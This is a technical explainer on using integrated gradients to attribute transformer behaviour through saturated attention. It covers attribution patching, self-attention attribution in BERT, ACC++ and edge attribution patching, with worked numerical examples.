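# Integrated gradients for attribution through saturated attention

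## Why one gradient fails on saturated attention, and what integration adds

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for dividing a change in a neural network's output among the quantities that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to explain predictions in terms of inputs, such as the pixels that led an image classifier to its label or the words in a question that led a text classifier to predict a numerical answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which internal parts of a network cause a given behaviour, have since applied it inside language models to attention heads, connections between components and learned features. They adopted it partly because a faster method, which relies on a single gradient, fails predictably when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The gradient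 with respect to whatever directed the weight there is then close to zero, so the faster method rates that part of the model as unimportant even though it may be essential.

### Attention, and how researchers test its parts

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. At each position a head computes a query vector. For every token up to that position it also has a key vector and a value vector. The attention score of a token is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions they have. The softmax function then converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into attention weights:

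wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The weights for one query are positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

To find out whether part of a model matters for a behaviour, researchers compare two runs. The clean run uses the prompt under study, and the corrupted run uses a matched prompt that calls for a different answer. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair in which the clean prompt names Barcelona as a city and leaves the country blank, while the corrupted prompt names Beijing. Activation patching replaces one internal activation in one run with its value from the other, recomputes the rest of the network, and measures the change in an output metric M, such as the log-probability of "Spain". The replacement can go in either direction, but here the corrupted value goes into the clean run. The effect is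 M before the patch minus M after it, so a positive effect means that the activation was supporting the clean answer.

Activation patching is a direct causal test, but each patch needs its own forward pass through the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, so patching each one individually is impractical.

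Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, set out a shortcut. Treat M as a straight-line function of each activation a, with the slope that it has in the run being patched, and read the effect off the line:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M(a_clean)

Here ∇M is the gradient, the list of slopes of M with respect to each number in the activation. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, computes these slopes for every activation in the network in one backward pass, so attribution patching can score every activation with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. However, the method assumes that M follows a straight line between the two values of a, so the estimate is off if M bends between them. If M is flat at a_clean, the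 estimate is close to zero however much M changes further along.

### The two-token case

The softmax has exactly such flat stretches. Suppose that a query has only two tokens to attend to, with scores s₁ and s₂. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(s₁) gives the weight on the first token as

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = s₁ − s₂.

This is the sigmoid function σ(s), an S-shaped curve that depends only on the difference between the scores. Its slope, w(1 − w), peaks at 0.25 when the two tokens share the weight equally and falls towards zero as either w or 1 − w approaches zero. The function is saturated where its output barely responds to small changes in its input.

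Now let s be 8 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and take w as the output. Patching s from 8 to 0 moves the weight from 0.9997 to 0.5, a fall of 0.4997. The slope at s = 8 is 0.000335, which multiplied by the distance of 8 gives an estimated fall of 0.0027, about half a percent of the true fall. The estimate is too small by a factor of 186, and an error of that size can push an activation that belongs near the top of a ranking so low that it goes unnoticed.

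The error depends heavily on how far into the flat region the clean run sits:

| Clean value of s, patched to 0 | True fall in weight | Fall estimated from one gradient | Share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2311 | 0.1966 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.3808 | 0.2100 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.4820 | 0.0707 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.4997 | 0.0027 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 0.5000 | 0.00007 | 0.01% |

The true effect hardly changes below the third row, while the estimate collapses. So the more decisively a head attends, the less credit its scores get. The linear estimate is reasonably accurate away from the flat region. Nanda guessed that attribution patching would handle a weight that goes from 0.3 to 0.7, and the arithmetic supports this. The slope at 0.3 is 0.21 and the scores must move by 1.69, which gives an estimate of 0.36 against a true change of 0.40.

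Taking the gradient in the other run can turn an underestimate into an overestimate. When patching s from 0 to 8, the slope at the start is 0.25, so the estimate is 2.0. This is four times the true change and more than the largest possible change in an attention weight, which is 1. Nanda considers an overestimate less harmful, because researchers can check the top-ranked candidates with real activation patching and discard the false positives, but they would not check a component that the estimate missed. But switching runs does not always help. If s is 8 in one run and −8 in the other, the curve is nearly flat at both ends, and either gradient gives an estimate of 0.0054 for a change of 0.9993.

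The two-token case also covers real heads, which attend to many tokens. If one score sⱼ varies and the others stay fixed, its weight wⱼ is again a sigmoid, σ(sⱼ − c), where c is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. With 100 other tokens at a score of 0, c is 4.6, so the favoured token needs a score of 12.6 to be as saturated as in the example. If every score may vary, the slopes form a matrix. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the derivative of wⱼ as wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) with respect to its own score and −wⱼwᵢ with respect to another token's score sᵢ. When one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, every entry in the matrix contains a factor close to 0, so the whole matrix is close to 0.

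Queries and keys influence the head's output only through that matrix. *Echo* (2026) proves that the query's gradient shrinks as attention concentrates. The favoured token's value vector keeps its gradient because the head multiplies it by the attention weight, which is nearly 1. A saturated head can therefore get a sound score for the information it carries and almost none for the queries and keys that determine where that information comes from.

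The neglected token has the same problem at the low end of the sigmoid. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) states that a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). In the example, the second token has a weight of 0.000335, and log(1/0.000335) is 8, which is the distance to the middle of the sigmoid. No measurement at the starting point shows that a change of 8 would have a large effect and a change of 2 almost none.

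### What goes missing in real models

This doesn't show that saturation matters in practice. In his first test, Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the prompt names two people and the model must name the one who receives something. The estimates were good for the heads' outputs, queries, keys and attention weights. They were poor for the residual stream, the running sum of all components' outputs, where a patch changes a great deal at once. He still expected trouble in circuits with "a few crucial attention pattern weights" that start close to zero or one.

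Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, they treated each head's query, key, value and output at each position as a separate activation. They measured each activation's true effect by activation patching and compared its rank with the one attribution patching gave it. Attribution patching ranked many activations with large true effects far too low, especially queries and keys. For many of these, the patch had changed some attention weight by a large amount, as expected if saturation was the cause.

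That pattern alone is circumstantial evidence, but they also ran something close to a controlled experiment. They recomputed the softmax exactly for each patched query and key and kept the gradient for everything after it, which is one of the two repairs in their improved method, AtP\*. This markedly reduced the number of missed queries and keys. Since only the treatment of the softmax had changed, using the gradient there very likely caused those errors.

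The plot behind this finding covers one model and one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues also identified a cause of missed components unrelated to flat regions. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers. When these two effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can reduce the estimated total to near zero. Saturation makes plain attribution patching fail badly on particular activations, but the method still found the important components with less compute than the other approximations the team tried.

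Researchers disagree about how much of the total error comes from saturated attention. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Edin and colleagues, who developed a rival correction called GIM, consider an easily saturated softmax gradient a major reason gradient-based attribution fails in language models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that the dominant error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and that the nonlinearity at the patched component contributes little. They write the error as a Taylor remainder whose leading term is the curvature of M in the direction of the patch. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature at the component, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04.

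These positions conflict less than they seem to. In Zhang and Wang's derivation, the local curvature comes from a neuron's activation function in the feed-forward blocks. A query or key feeds directly into a softmax, so its local nonlinearity is the saturated softmax itself, and this is where Kramár and colleagues found their misses. A head's output comes after its own softmax, so any saturated softmax that distorts its score belongs to a later head, which Zhang and Wang's analysis counts as part of the downstream response. Someone who scores only head outputs may therefore gain little from a fix aimed at the patched head's own softmax, and saturation in later heads may still distort their scores.

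### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues use a simpler example than the sigmoid, a function f(x) that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 thereafter. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method based on that gradient gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1. They say this violates an axiom they call sensitivity, which requires that if two inputs differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives some credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) generalizes the point. Saturation is a property of the function's shape around one point, so it can affect any method that uses only information from that point.

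Their remedy is to collect gradients from the whole journey. Choose a baseline x′, the reference value at which the path starts, and draw a straight line from it to the actual value x. The position on the line is x′ + t(x − x′), where t runs from 0 to 1. The IG score of the i-th coordinate is the change in that coordinate times the average gradient along the line:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at x′ + t(x − x′).

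In the flat example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and x changes by 2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in f.

That the score comes out at the full change is no accident. Let g(t) be the value of F at position t on the line. As t increases, every coordinate moves at a constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

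g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

The attributions sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness requires F to be reasonably smooth along the line from the baseline to the input, but F need not be close to linear. It still holds if F has isolated kinks, as many networks do.

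For the saturated head, the baseline is s = 0 and the actual value is s = 8. The score is 8 times the average slope of the sigmoid between them, which by the same theorem equals the true effect of the patch, σ(8) − σ(0), or 0.4997. The average slope is 0.0625, compared with 0.000335 at s = 8, where attribution patching computes its only gradient. Almost all of the difference comes from the low end of the path. The stretch from s = 0 to s = 1.1 contributes half the total, and the stretch from 4 to 8 contributes under 4 percent. Integration also gives the correct effect when both ends are flat, because the line from −8 to 8 crosses the steep part in the middle. These results are for the exact integral. In practice, one averages the gradient over a finite number of points m, called the step count.

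### When one component moves, and when many do

IG matched activation patching to the last digit in the example, and this agreement extends far beyond two tokens. Let a be the activation of one model component, a vector of any length. Let F(a) be the output metric when the component has activation a, everything that does not depend on the component keeps its clean value, and everything downstream is recomputed. If we integrate from the corrupted activation, as the baseline, to the clean one, then by completeness the IG scores of the vector's coordinates sum to F(a_clean) − F(a_corrupted).

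F(a_clean) is the metric in the clean run, and F(a_corrupted) is the metric after the corrupted activation replaces the clean one, which is what activation patching measures. The component's total IG score therefore exactly equals its activation-patching effect, however many saturated heads lie downstream. This requires that only this component moves along the path, that the baseline is the same value one would patch in, and that the integral is exact.

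In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) replaced components of small trained transformers with their average activations and correlated the measured damage with the damage predicted by a single gradient and by IG. Across five versions of a two-layer model, the single gradient's correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three were negative. IG with 32 points, moving one component at a time, had a correlation above 0.9995 in all five. In Pythia-70m, the correlations were 0.05 for the single gradient and 0.98 for IG, but each rests on only six points, one per block.

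McCann argues that the single gradient fails because a fully trained model is close to a minimum of its loss, where gradients are small and noisy. A saturated softmax is a different source of flatness with the same result. He also points out that the near-perfect IG correlation is a tautology. Completeness makes the prediction and the measurement the same quantity, so their agreement only tests the numerical integration, not any claim about the model's mechanism.

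The identity also helps interpret published results. Zhang and Wang ran IG head by head with ten points and measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the error fell from 18.1 percent with a single gradient to 3.3 percent. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, it fell only from 68.7 to 63.9 percent. An exact integral between the two patched values should leave no error in either case. Adding points did not help on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where the error was 17 percent with ten points and still around 18 percent with 35 or more. A coarse sum would normally improve with that many extra points. This suggests that the remaining error arose because the path they integrated did not quite match the patch they measured, or because of a numerical problem, and not because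 integration inherently leaves an error of that size.

The identity fails when several components change together. For example, an attention score is the product of a query and a key. Suppose these are single numbers, 2 and 4 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and ignore the scaling factor, so that their product s is 8 in the clean run. The second token's score stays at 0. Patching the query alone takes s to 0 and lowers the attention weight by 0.4997. Patching the key alone has the same effect. The two effects sum to 0.9993, twice the effect of patching both at once, because either patch is enough to reduce s to 0.

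When IG moves both the query and the key from 0 to their clean values, the query at position t along the path is 2t, the key is 4t and the score is 8t². The integrals for the query and the key are each half of σ(8) − σ(0), or 0.2498, and they sum to 0.4997, as completeness requires. Each integral is a share of the joint effect, not the effect of any patch that one could carry out.

Redundancy distorts attribution in the opposite direction. Nanda contrasts a circuit that needs both A and B with one that needs only A or B. Patching gives each component the full effect in the first circuit, because removing either destroys the behaviour, and zero in the second, because removing one changes nothing. If we represent the two circuits by the functions xy and x + y − xy, with both variables going from 0 to 1, IG gives each variable one half in both cases. This is arguably an improvement for redundant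 parts, since together they do matter, but a researcher cannot determine from the scores alone which of the two circuits they are looking at.

IG also doesn't guarantee an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). x₁ is the smaller variable all along the straight line from baseline to input, so it alone determines the output, and IG gives it all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the variables can be switched from baseline to input, gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". Economists faced the same problem in dividing the cost of a shared project fairly, and IG corresponds to one of their solutions, the Aumann–Shapley method.

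Several arguments support this division. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always gives interchangeable variables equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that four other sets of axioms do single out IG within a class of methods. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on using IG between hidden layers, gives a reason specific to those layers. They have no natural coordinates, so if we rotate the coordinates until the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should receive all the credit. Among path methods, only the straight line guarantees this.

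In the comments on the post, a sceptic argued that attribution methods shouldn't have to satisfy completeness, because no sensible method can. The reply was that scores with no fixed total hardly count as attributions. The objection is weak when only one component changes, because completeness then just restates a causal effect. It is stronger when many components change. In the query and key example, each part has an effect of 0.4997 on its own, and only the requirement that the scores add up reduces them to 0.2498.

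### Why integrate at all

There is no reason to use IG for the total score of a single component, since it takes m gradients to reproduce what activation patching computes in one forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that head-by-head IG with ten points takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each prompt needs 10,240 backward passes. Patching each head directly would take 1,024 forward passes and give the true effects.

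IG scales better than patching because a backward pass returns the slope for every coordinate of every activation, while a forward pass with a patch returns only the effect of that patch. If a thousand components move along the path together, m backward passes score all of them, and the same number of passes would score a million. Apollo Research compares IG with ablation for measuring how strongly each of d features in one layer affects each of d features in a later layer. Ablation needs about d² forward passes. IG needs on the order of d backward passes for each point on the path, because each pass covers all the earlier features for one later feature. With d = 1,000 and ten points, IG needs about ten thousand backward passes, compared with about a million forward passes for ablation.

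So the method saves compute only when many quantities share a path, and then their individual scores are no longer patching effects. This is a serious problem when whole heads from different layers move together, because each score is a share in a joint change of the entire network, and patching a single head can't confirm it. The problem is much smaller when the path moves one component and the scored quantities are the parts that add up to it. Suppose a component's activation is a sum of 16,000 features. Patching them one by one takes 16,000 forward passes, while ten points on a path take ten forward and ten backward passes. The division among the features is still a matter of convention, but their total has to match the effect of patching the whole component, which one more forward pass can check.

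## Scoring attention weights and the inputs that produced them

A large attention weight has no effect on a model's output if later layers don't use the value vector it multiplies, so a word that receives 90 percent of a head's weight isn't necessarily important. In 2020 Hao, Dong, Wei and Xu proposed self-attention attribution, which uses IG to measure how much each attention weight contributes to the model's output.

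### Scaling the weights of one layer

The method handles one layer at a time. Let A be all the attention weights in the layer, and let A_h be the table of weights for head h. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i's query gives to token j. Let F(A) be the model's output, such as the probability of the correct label, when this layer uses the weights A and the later layers run as usual.

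First run the model normally and record A. Then multiply every weight in the layer by 1/20, run the rest of the network, and compute the gradient of F with respect to each weight. Repeat this with 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the full weights, average the 20 gradients, and multiply each average by the actual weight:

Attr_h(A) ≈ A_h ⊙ (1/m) Σₖ ∂F((k/m)A)/∂A_h, with k running from 1 to m and m = 20.

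The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula is IG with a zero baseline, so by completeness the entries for all heads in the layer sum to approximately F(A) − F(0), where F(0) is the output when those heads pass nothing along. Information can still bypass the heads through the residual stream, so Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026) removed that bypass from their single-head classifier before applying the method in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*.

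Averaging gradients along the path helps when something after the layer is saturated. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. That token's value vector adds 8 to the logit of the correct class (the number that the final softmax converts into a probability), and the other class has a logit of 0. The final softmax is then the same sigmoid as in the earlier two-token case, with the same gap of 8. The weight times a single gradient captures about half a percent of the weight's effect, while IG from a starting weight of zero captures all of it. IG also corrects for saturated attention in later layers, because the model recomputes those layers' scores and weights at every point on the path.

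It doesn't work for the softmax that produced A. To see why, write the head's output at position i as oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. By the chain rule, the gradient of F with respect to Aᵢⱼ is the dot product of vⱼ with the gradient of F with respect to oᵢ. The value vectors come from earlier layers and stay fixed along the path, so

Attrᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ vⱼ · ḡᵢ,

where ḡᵢ is the average gradient with respect to the head's output at position i. The score measures how far the weighted value vector pushes the output in a direction that the rest of the network responds to. Queries and keys appear nowhere in it except through the finished weight Aᵢⱼ. The path also passes through tables that no softmax could produce, since halfway along it each row sums to one half.

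Self-attention attribution does not integrate through the layer's own softmax. A head with an attention weight of 0.9997 can therefore get full credit for the information it carries, but the scores cannot show which queries and keys produced that weight.

### Pruning heads in BERT

Hao and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a text-encoding model that Google released in 2018. They used the version with 12 layers of 12 heads and fine-tuned it on four classification datasets. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI and RTE, whether a film review is positive in SST-2, and whether two sentences are paraphrases in MRPC.

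They first compared how well attribution and average attention weight identify the heads that matter. Removing the heads with the highest attribution reduced accuracy more than removing those with the highest average weight. The formula above explains this, since a large weight on a value vector nearly perpendicular to ḡᵢ receives almost no attribution.

To rank heads across the whole model, they took the largest entry in each head's attribution table and averaged it over held-out examples x:

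I_h = Eₓ[max(Attr_h(A))].

The main competitor was a score that needs only one gradient, from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ_h, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is absent. A head's importance is then the average size of the slope of the loss L with respect to its mask:

I_h = Eₓ|∂L/∂ξ_h|.

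Scoring every head takes one forward and one backward pass per batch of examples. Michel and colleagues pruned 40 percent of BERT's heads, lowest-ranked first, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on MNLI.

Hao and colleagues described their ranking as only competitive overall with the one-gradient ranking. The gap was widest on MNLI with 10 percent of the heads left (about 14 of 144), where the model kept roughly 60 percent accuracy under their ranking and roughly 40 percent under the one-gradient ranking. Guessing would give about 33 percent, because MNLI has three classes of similar size.

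It is hard to say how much of that gap integration explains. Multiplying a head's output by ξ_h is the same as multiplying all its attention weights by ξ_h, so at ξ_h = 1 the chain rule gives

∂L/∂ξ_h = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ.

The one-gradient score therefore sums the products of weight and gradient over the whole table, while Hao and colleagues took the largest single entry. The two rankings differ both in how they summarize a head and in whether they average gradients along a path, so a clean test would change only one of these at a time.

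The one-gradient score may also work well because it averages over many examples. When the model is nearly certain of its prediction, the final softmax is saturated and every head's gradient is small. Examples where the model is less certain therefore dominate the average, and a single gradient is more informative on those. This averaging doesn't help a researcher who wants to explain one confident prediction.

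Pruning also tests the effect of removing many heads together. When most heads are redundant given the others, the effect of removing one head is a poor guide to this. Michel and colleagues tried ranking heads by how much performance fell when each was removed alone, but the gradient score gave better results. In the encoder of a translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and half of those removals improved the translations.

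Single gradients remain common for this purpose. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses Michel and colleagues' head score. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) set negative gradients to zero, then multiply each attention weight by its gradient. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) builds a pruning criterion on Michel and colleagues' score, but points out that a head focused on a few tokens and one that spreads its attention widely can receive similar scores if their outputs are comparable.

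Hao and colleagues also drew attribution trees from their scores. They added up the heads' tables in each layer, kept the strongest connections, and traced them from the token that the classifier reads at the top of the model down to individual words. The tree shows which words the model combines and at what depth. To check the scores further, they inserted highly attributed word patterns into other inputs and found that this could change BERT's predictions.

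### Why the head attended there

Knowing that an attention weight matters can leave unexplained how the model computed it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method, which treated attention weights as constants, correctly traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" token but didn't explain how the model selected that token.

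Their solution starts from the attention score before the softmax. They split the activations at the query and key positions into sparse autoencoder features. These features are directions in the activations found by a separately trained network, and only a few are active at a time. Because the score is a product of a query and a key, it equals a sum of terms, most of which pair one query feature with one key feature. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side of those heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

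This decomposition is exact and needs no gradient, but it explains a token's score, while the head uses the weight that the softmax computes from all the scores. The softmax cancels a term that adds 6 to every token's score, though that term can look decisive if only one token's score is decomposed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition between positions, and that they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

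### Integrating through the softmax

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use IG to divide a single attention weight among the upstream contributions that produced it. Their method, ACC++, includes the softmax in the calculation.

The contributions are the outputs of the token embedding and all earlier components, which add up in the residual stream. The team splits each output further along the singular vectors of the head's query–key matrix, which are paired directions the head uses to compare a query token with a key token. Each combination of a component and a direction is one candidate. One calculation holds the keys fixed and divides up the query side, where a candidate is part of what an earlier component wrote at the attending position. A separate calculation holds the query fixed and divides up the key side. Within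 each calculation, the attention scores are a sum over candidates, so the path never multiplies a changing query by a changing key. Each calculation accounts for the whole weight from its own side, so adding the two sets of results would count everything twice.

Number the tokens so that token 1 is the one whose weight needs explaining, and let cᵢⱼ be the amount that candidate i adds to the score of token j. Summing over candidates gives the actual score, sⱼ = Σᵢcᵢⱼ. Now give each candidate a strength between 0 and 1. A small increase in the strength of candidate i raises each score sⱼ in proportion to cᵢⱼ. By the softmax derivatives given earlier, w₁ then changes at the rate

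cᵢ₁w₁(1 − w₁) − Σⱼ≠₁ cᵢⱼw₁wⱼ = w₁(cᵢ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼcᵢⱼ).

The sum on the right covers all tokens, including token 1. If every strength rises together from 0 to 1, the scores at position t on the path are t·sⱼ. Writing wⱼ(t) for the weights they produce, the IG score of candidate i is

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ w₁(t) (cᵢ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼ(t)cᵢⱼ) dt.

At t = 0 all attention scores are zero and each of the n available tokens has weight 1/n, so by completeness the candidates' attribution scores sum to w₁ − 1/n. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps and need no backward pass, because the formula already contains the derivative. The weights wⱼ(t) depend only on the total attention scores, so the same weights can be used for every candidate.

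The subtracted sum, or competition term, is the candidate's average contribution to all the tokens' scores, weighted by the attention each token receives at that point on the path. A candidate gets credit only to the extent that its contribution to token 1's score exceeds this average. A candidate that raises every score by the same amount therefore gets zero credit, while one that lowers another token's score without changing token 1's gets positive credit.

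### A two-token case

With two tokens the integrand simplifies to w₁(t)w₂(t)(cᵢ₁ − cᵢ₂), and w₁w₂ is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope's average along the path is (σ(s) − 0.5)/s, where s = s₁ − s₂ is the gap between the scores. A candidate's credit is therefore its share of the gap, multiplied by the total change in the weight:

IGᵢ = (cᵢ₁ − cᵢ₂)/s × (σ(s) − 0.5).

Take scores of 10 and 2, so that the gap is 8 and the weight on token 1 is 0.9997, and suppose that four candidates produced them:

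| Candidate | Adds to s₁ | Adds to s₂ | Adds to the gap | IG score | w₁ if it alone is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.312 | 0.953 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| R | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.982 |
| S | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.062 | 0.9999 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.500 | |

Q contributes the most to the winning score but has no effect on the weight. R receives half of the total attribution because it lowers the rival score, although it contributes nothing to the winning score.

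The last column shows that removing candidates one at a time makes both causes of the head's attention look minor. Removing P alone or R alone barely changes the weight, because either is enough to keep the head near saturation, but removing both lowers the gap to −1 and the weight to 0.269. This is why one wouldn't simply remove each candidate in turn, even though recomputing a single softmax takes little compute.

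ACC++ deals with this by removing candidates cumulatively, starting with the highest IG score, and recomputing the actual weight after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold, which Franco and colleagues set between 1.5/n and 2.5/n. With two tokens and the lower setting, the threshold is 0.75. Removing P leaves the weight at 0.953, and removing R as well brings it to 0.269, so the procedure stops with P and R as its explanation. The IG scores affect only the order of removal, because the stopping test uses the actual softmax weight.

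### When integration changes the ranking

In the two-token case, a single gradient at the actual scores would give P, Q, R and S attributions in the same proportions as integrated gradients does, but about 186 times too small. Integration therefore corrects the size of the attributions in this case without changing their ranking.

With three or more tokens the ranking can change as well. The integrand is equal to w₁ Σⱼ wⱼ(cᵢ₁ − cᵢⱼ), so each rival counts in proportion to the weight it holds at that point on the path. Suppose the scores are 8, 4 and 0. At the end of the path, token 2 has about 55 times the weight of token 3, so a single gradient there almost ignores anything that holds token 3 down. At the start the two rivals count equally. Averaged over the whole path, token 2 counts about 2.9 times as much as token 3. Compare three candidates that might lie behind these scores:

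| What the candidate does | Single gradient | IG score | Fall in w₁ if it alone is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers token 2's score by 1 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.029 |
| Lowers token 3's score by 5 | 0.002 | 0.165 | 0.045 |
| Lowers token 3's score by 3 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.006 |

The single gradient gives the first candidate about eleven times the attribution of the second, although removing the second has a larger effect. IG orders those two correctly, but it places the third slightly above the first, even though removing the third has only about a fifth of the effect of removing the first. Without the third candidate, token 3's score would rise only from 0 to 3, still far behind. Much of the third candidate's IG attribution comes from early in the path, where token 3 competed strongly for attention, which it no longer does at the actual scores. The average can therefore overrate the suppression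 of weakly competing tokens, which is a good reason to check the attention weight after each removal, as ACC++ does.

An earlier version of the method, described in Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, goes to the opposite extreme. It replaces the softmax with relative attention, a linear quantity equal to the chosen token's score minus the average score of all the others. Setting t = 0 in the integrand gives the same quantity times a constant, so ranking contributions by relative attention is equivalent to using a single gradient at the start of the path, where every rival counts equally no matter how little attention it eventually gets.

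### Tracing whole circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. ACC++ traces a circuit by starting from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It finds the upstream components that account for each relevant attention weight, then repeats the process from those components. On indirect object identification, its circuits average 154 connections in GPT-2 Small, compared with 639 for the earlier method, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 7,086. They overlap with published reference circuits about as much as the earlier method's circuits do. Franco and colleagues also report that intervening on the contributions they identified changed task performance much more than intervening on random ones.

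The smaller circuits can't be attributed to integration alone, because the published comparison changes both the scoring and the choice of candidates. The earlier method chose components and directions separately, while ACC++ considers each combination, so its candidates are more precise before any scoring.

The results do include an explanation that attention weights alone could not have supplied. In GPT-2 Small, one head in layer 9 attends to the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. Scores for the finished attention weights could look the same in both cases, but the head's inputs differ. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and the layer 9 head uses that signal. When the correct name comes first, this signal would point to the wrong person, and the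 head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive because a language model wrote them, but the difference in inputs is visible in the vectors themselves.

A high IG score in this procedure means that a contribution helped produce an attention weight, but that weight may not affect the answer. Self-attention attribution has the reverse limitation, since it scores a weight's effect on the answer but does not identify what produced the weight. Another limitation of ACC++ is that it traces only attention. It can find that a feed-forward block wrote a contribution that attracted a head, but it does not trace what caused the block to write it.

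## Scoring the connections between components

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every connection in the model, including those into and out of the feed-forward blocks that ACC++ cannot trace through. Because it relies on a single gradient, it can miss important connections when attention is saturated. Its successor, EAP-IG, averages gradients along a path instead. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default method.

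### Every edge from one backward pass

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and each later component takes the running sum as input. An edge connects the output of one component, the sender, to an input of a later component, the receiver. Heads have separate inputs for queries, keys and values, so an earlier component has three edges into each later head. GPT-2 Small has 157 senders (the embedding layer, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks) and 445 receiving inputs (three per head, one per feed-forward block and one for the final output). Of its 32,491 edges, 20,880, or 64 percent, enter a query or a key and therefore act through a softmax.

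To patch a single edge, one replaces the sender's clean output with its corrupted output in the receiver's input only. Other components still read the clean version directly. This takes one forward pass per edge. EAP estimates the result from the gradient:

EAP(u → v) = (z_u,clean − z_u,corr) · ∇ᵥM(clean)

Here z_u is the output of sender u, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of receiver v.

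One backward pass is enough because a receiver's input is a sum. A small change in any term of the sum changes the input by the same amount, so all the edges into one receiver have the same gradient. Two forward passes give the 157 differences in output, and one backward pass gives the 445 gradients. Each of the 32,491 scores is the dot product of one difference and one gradient.

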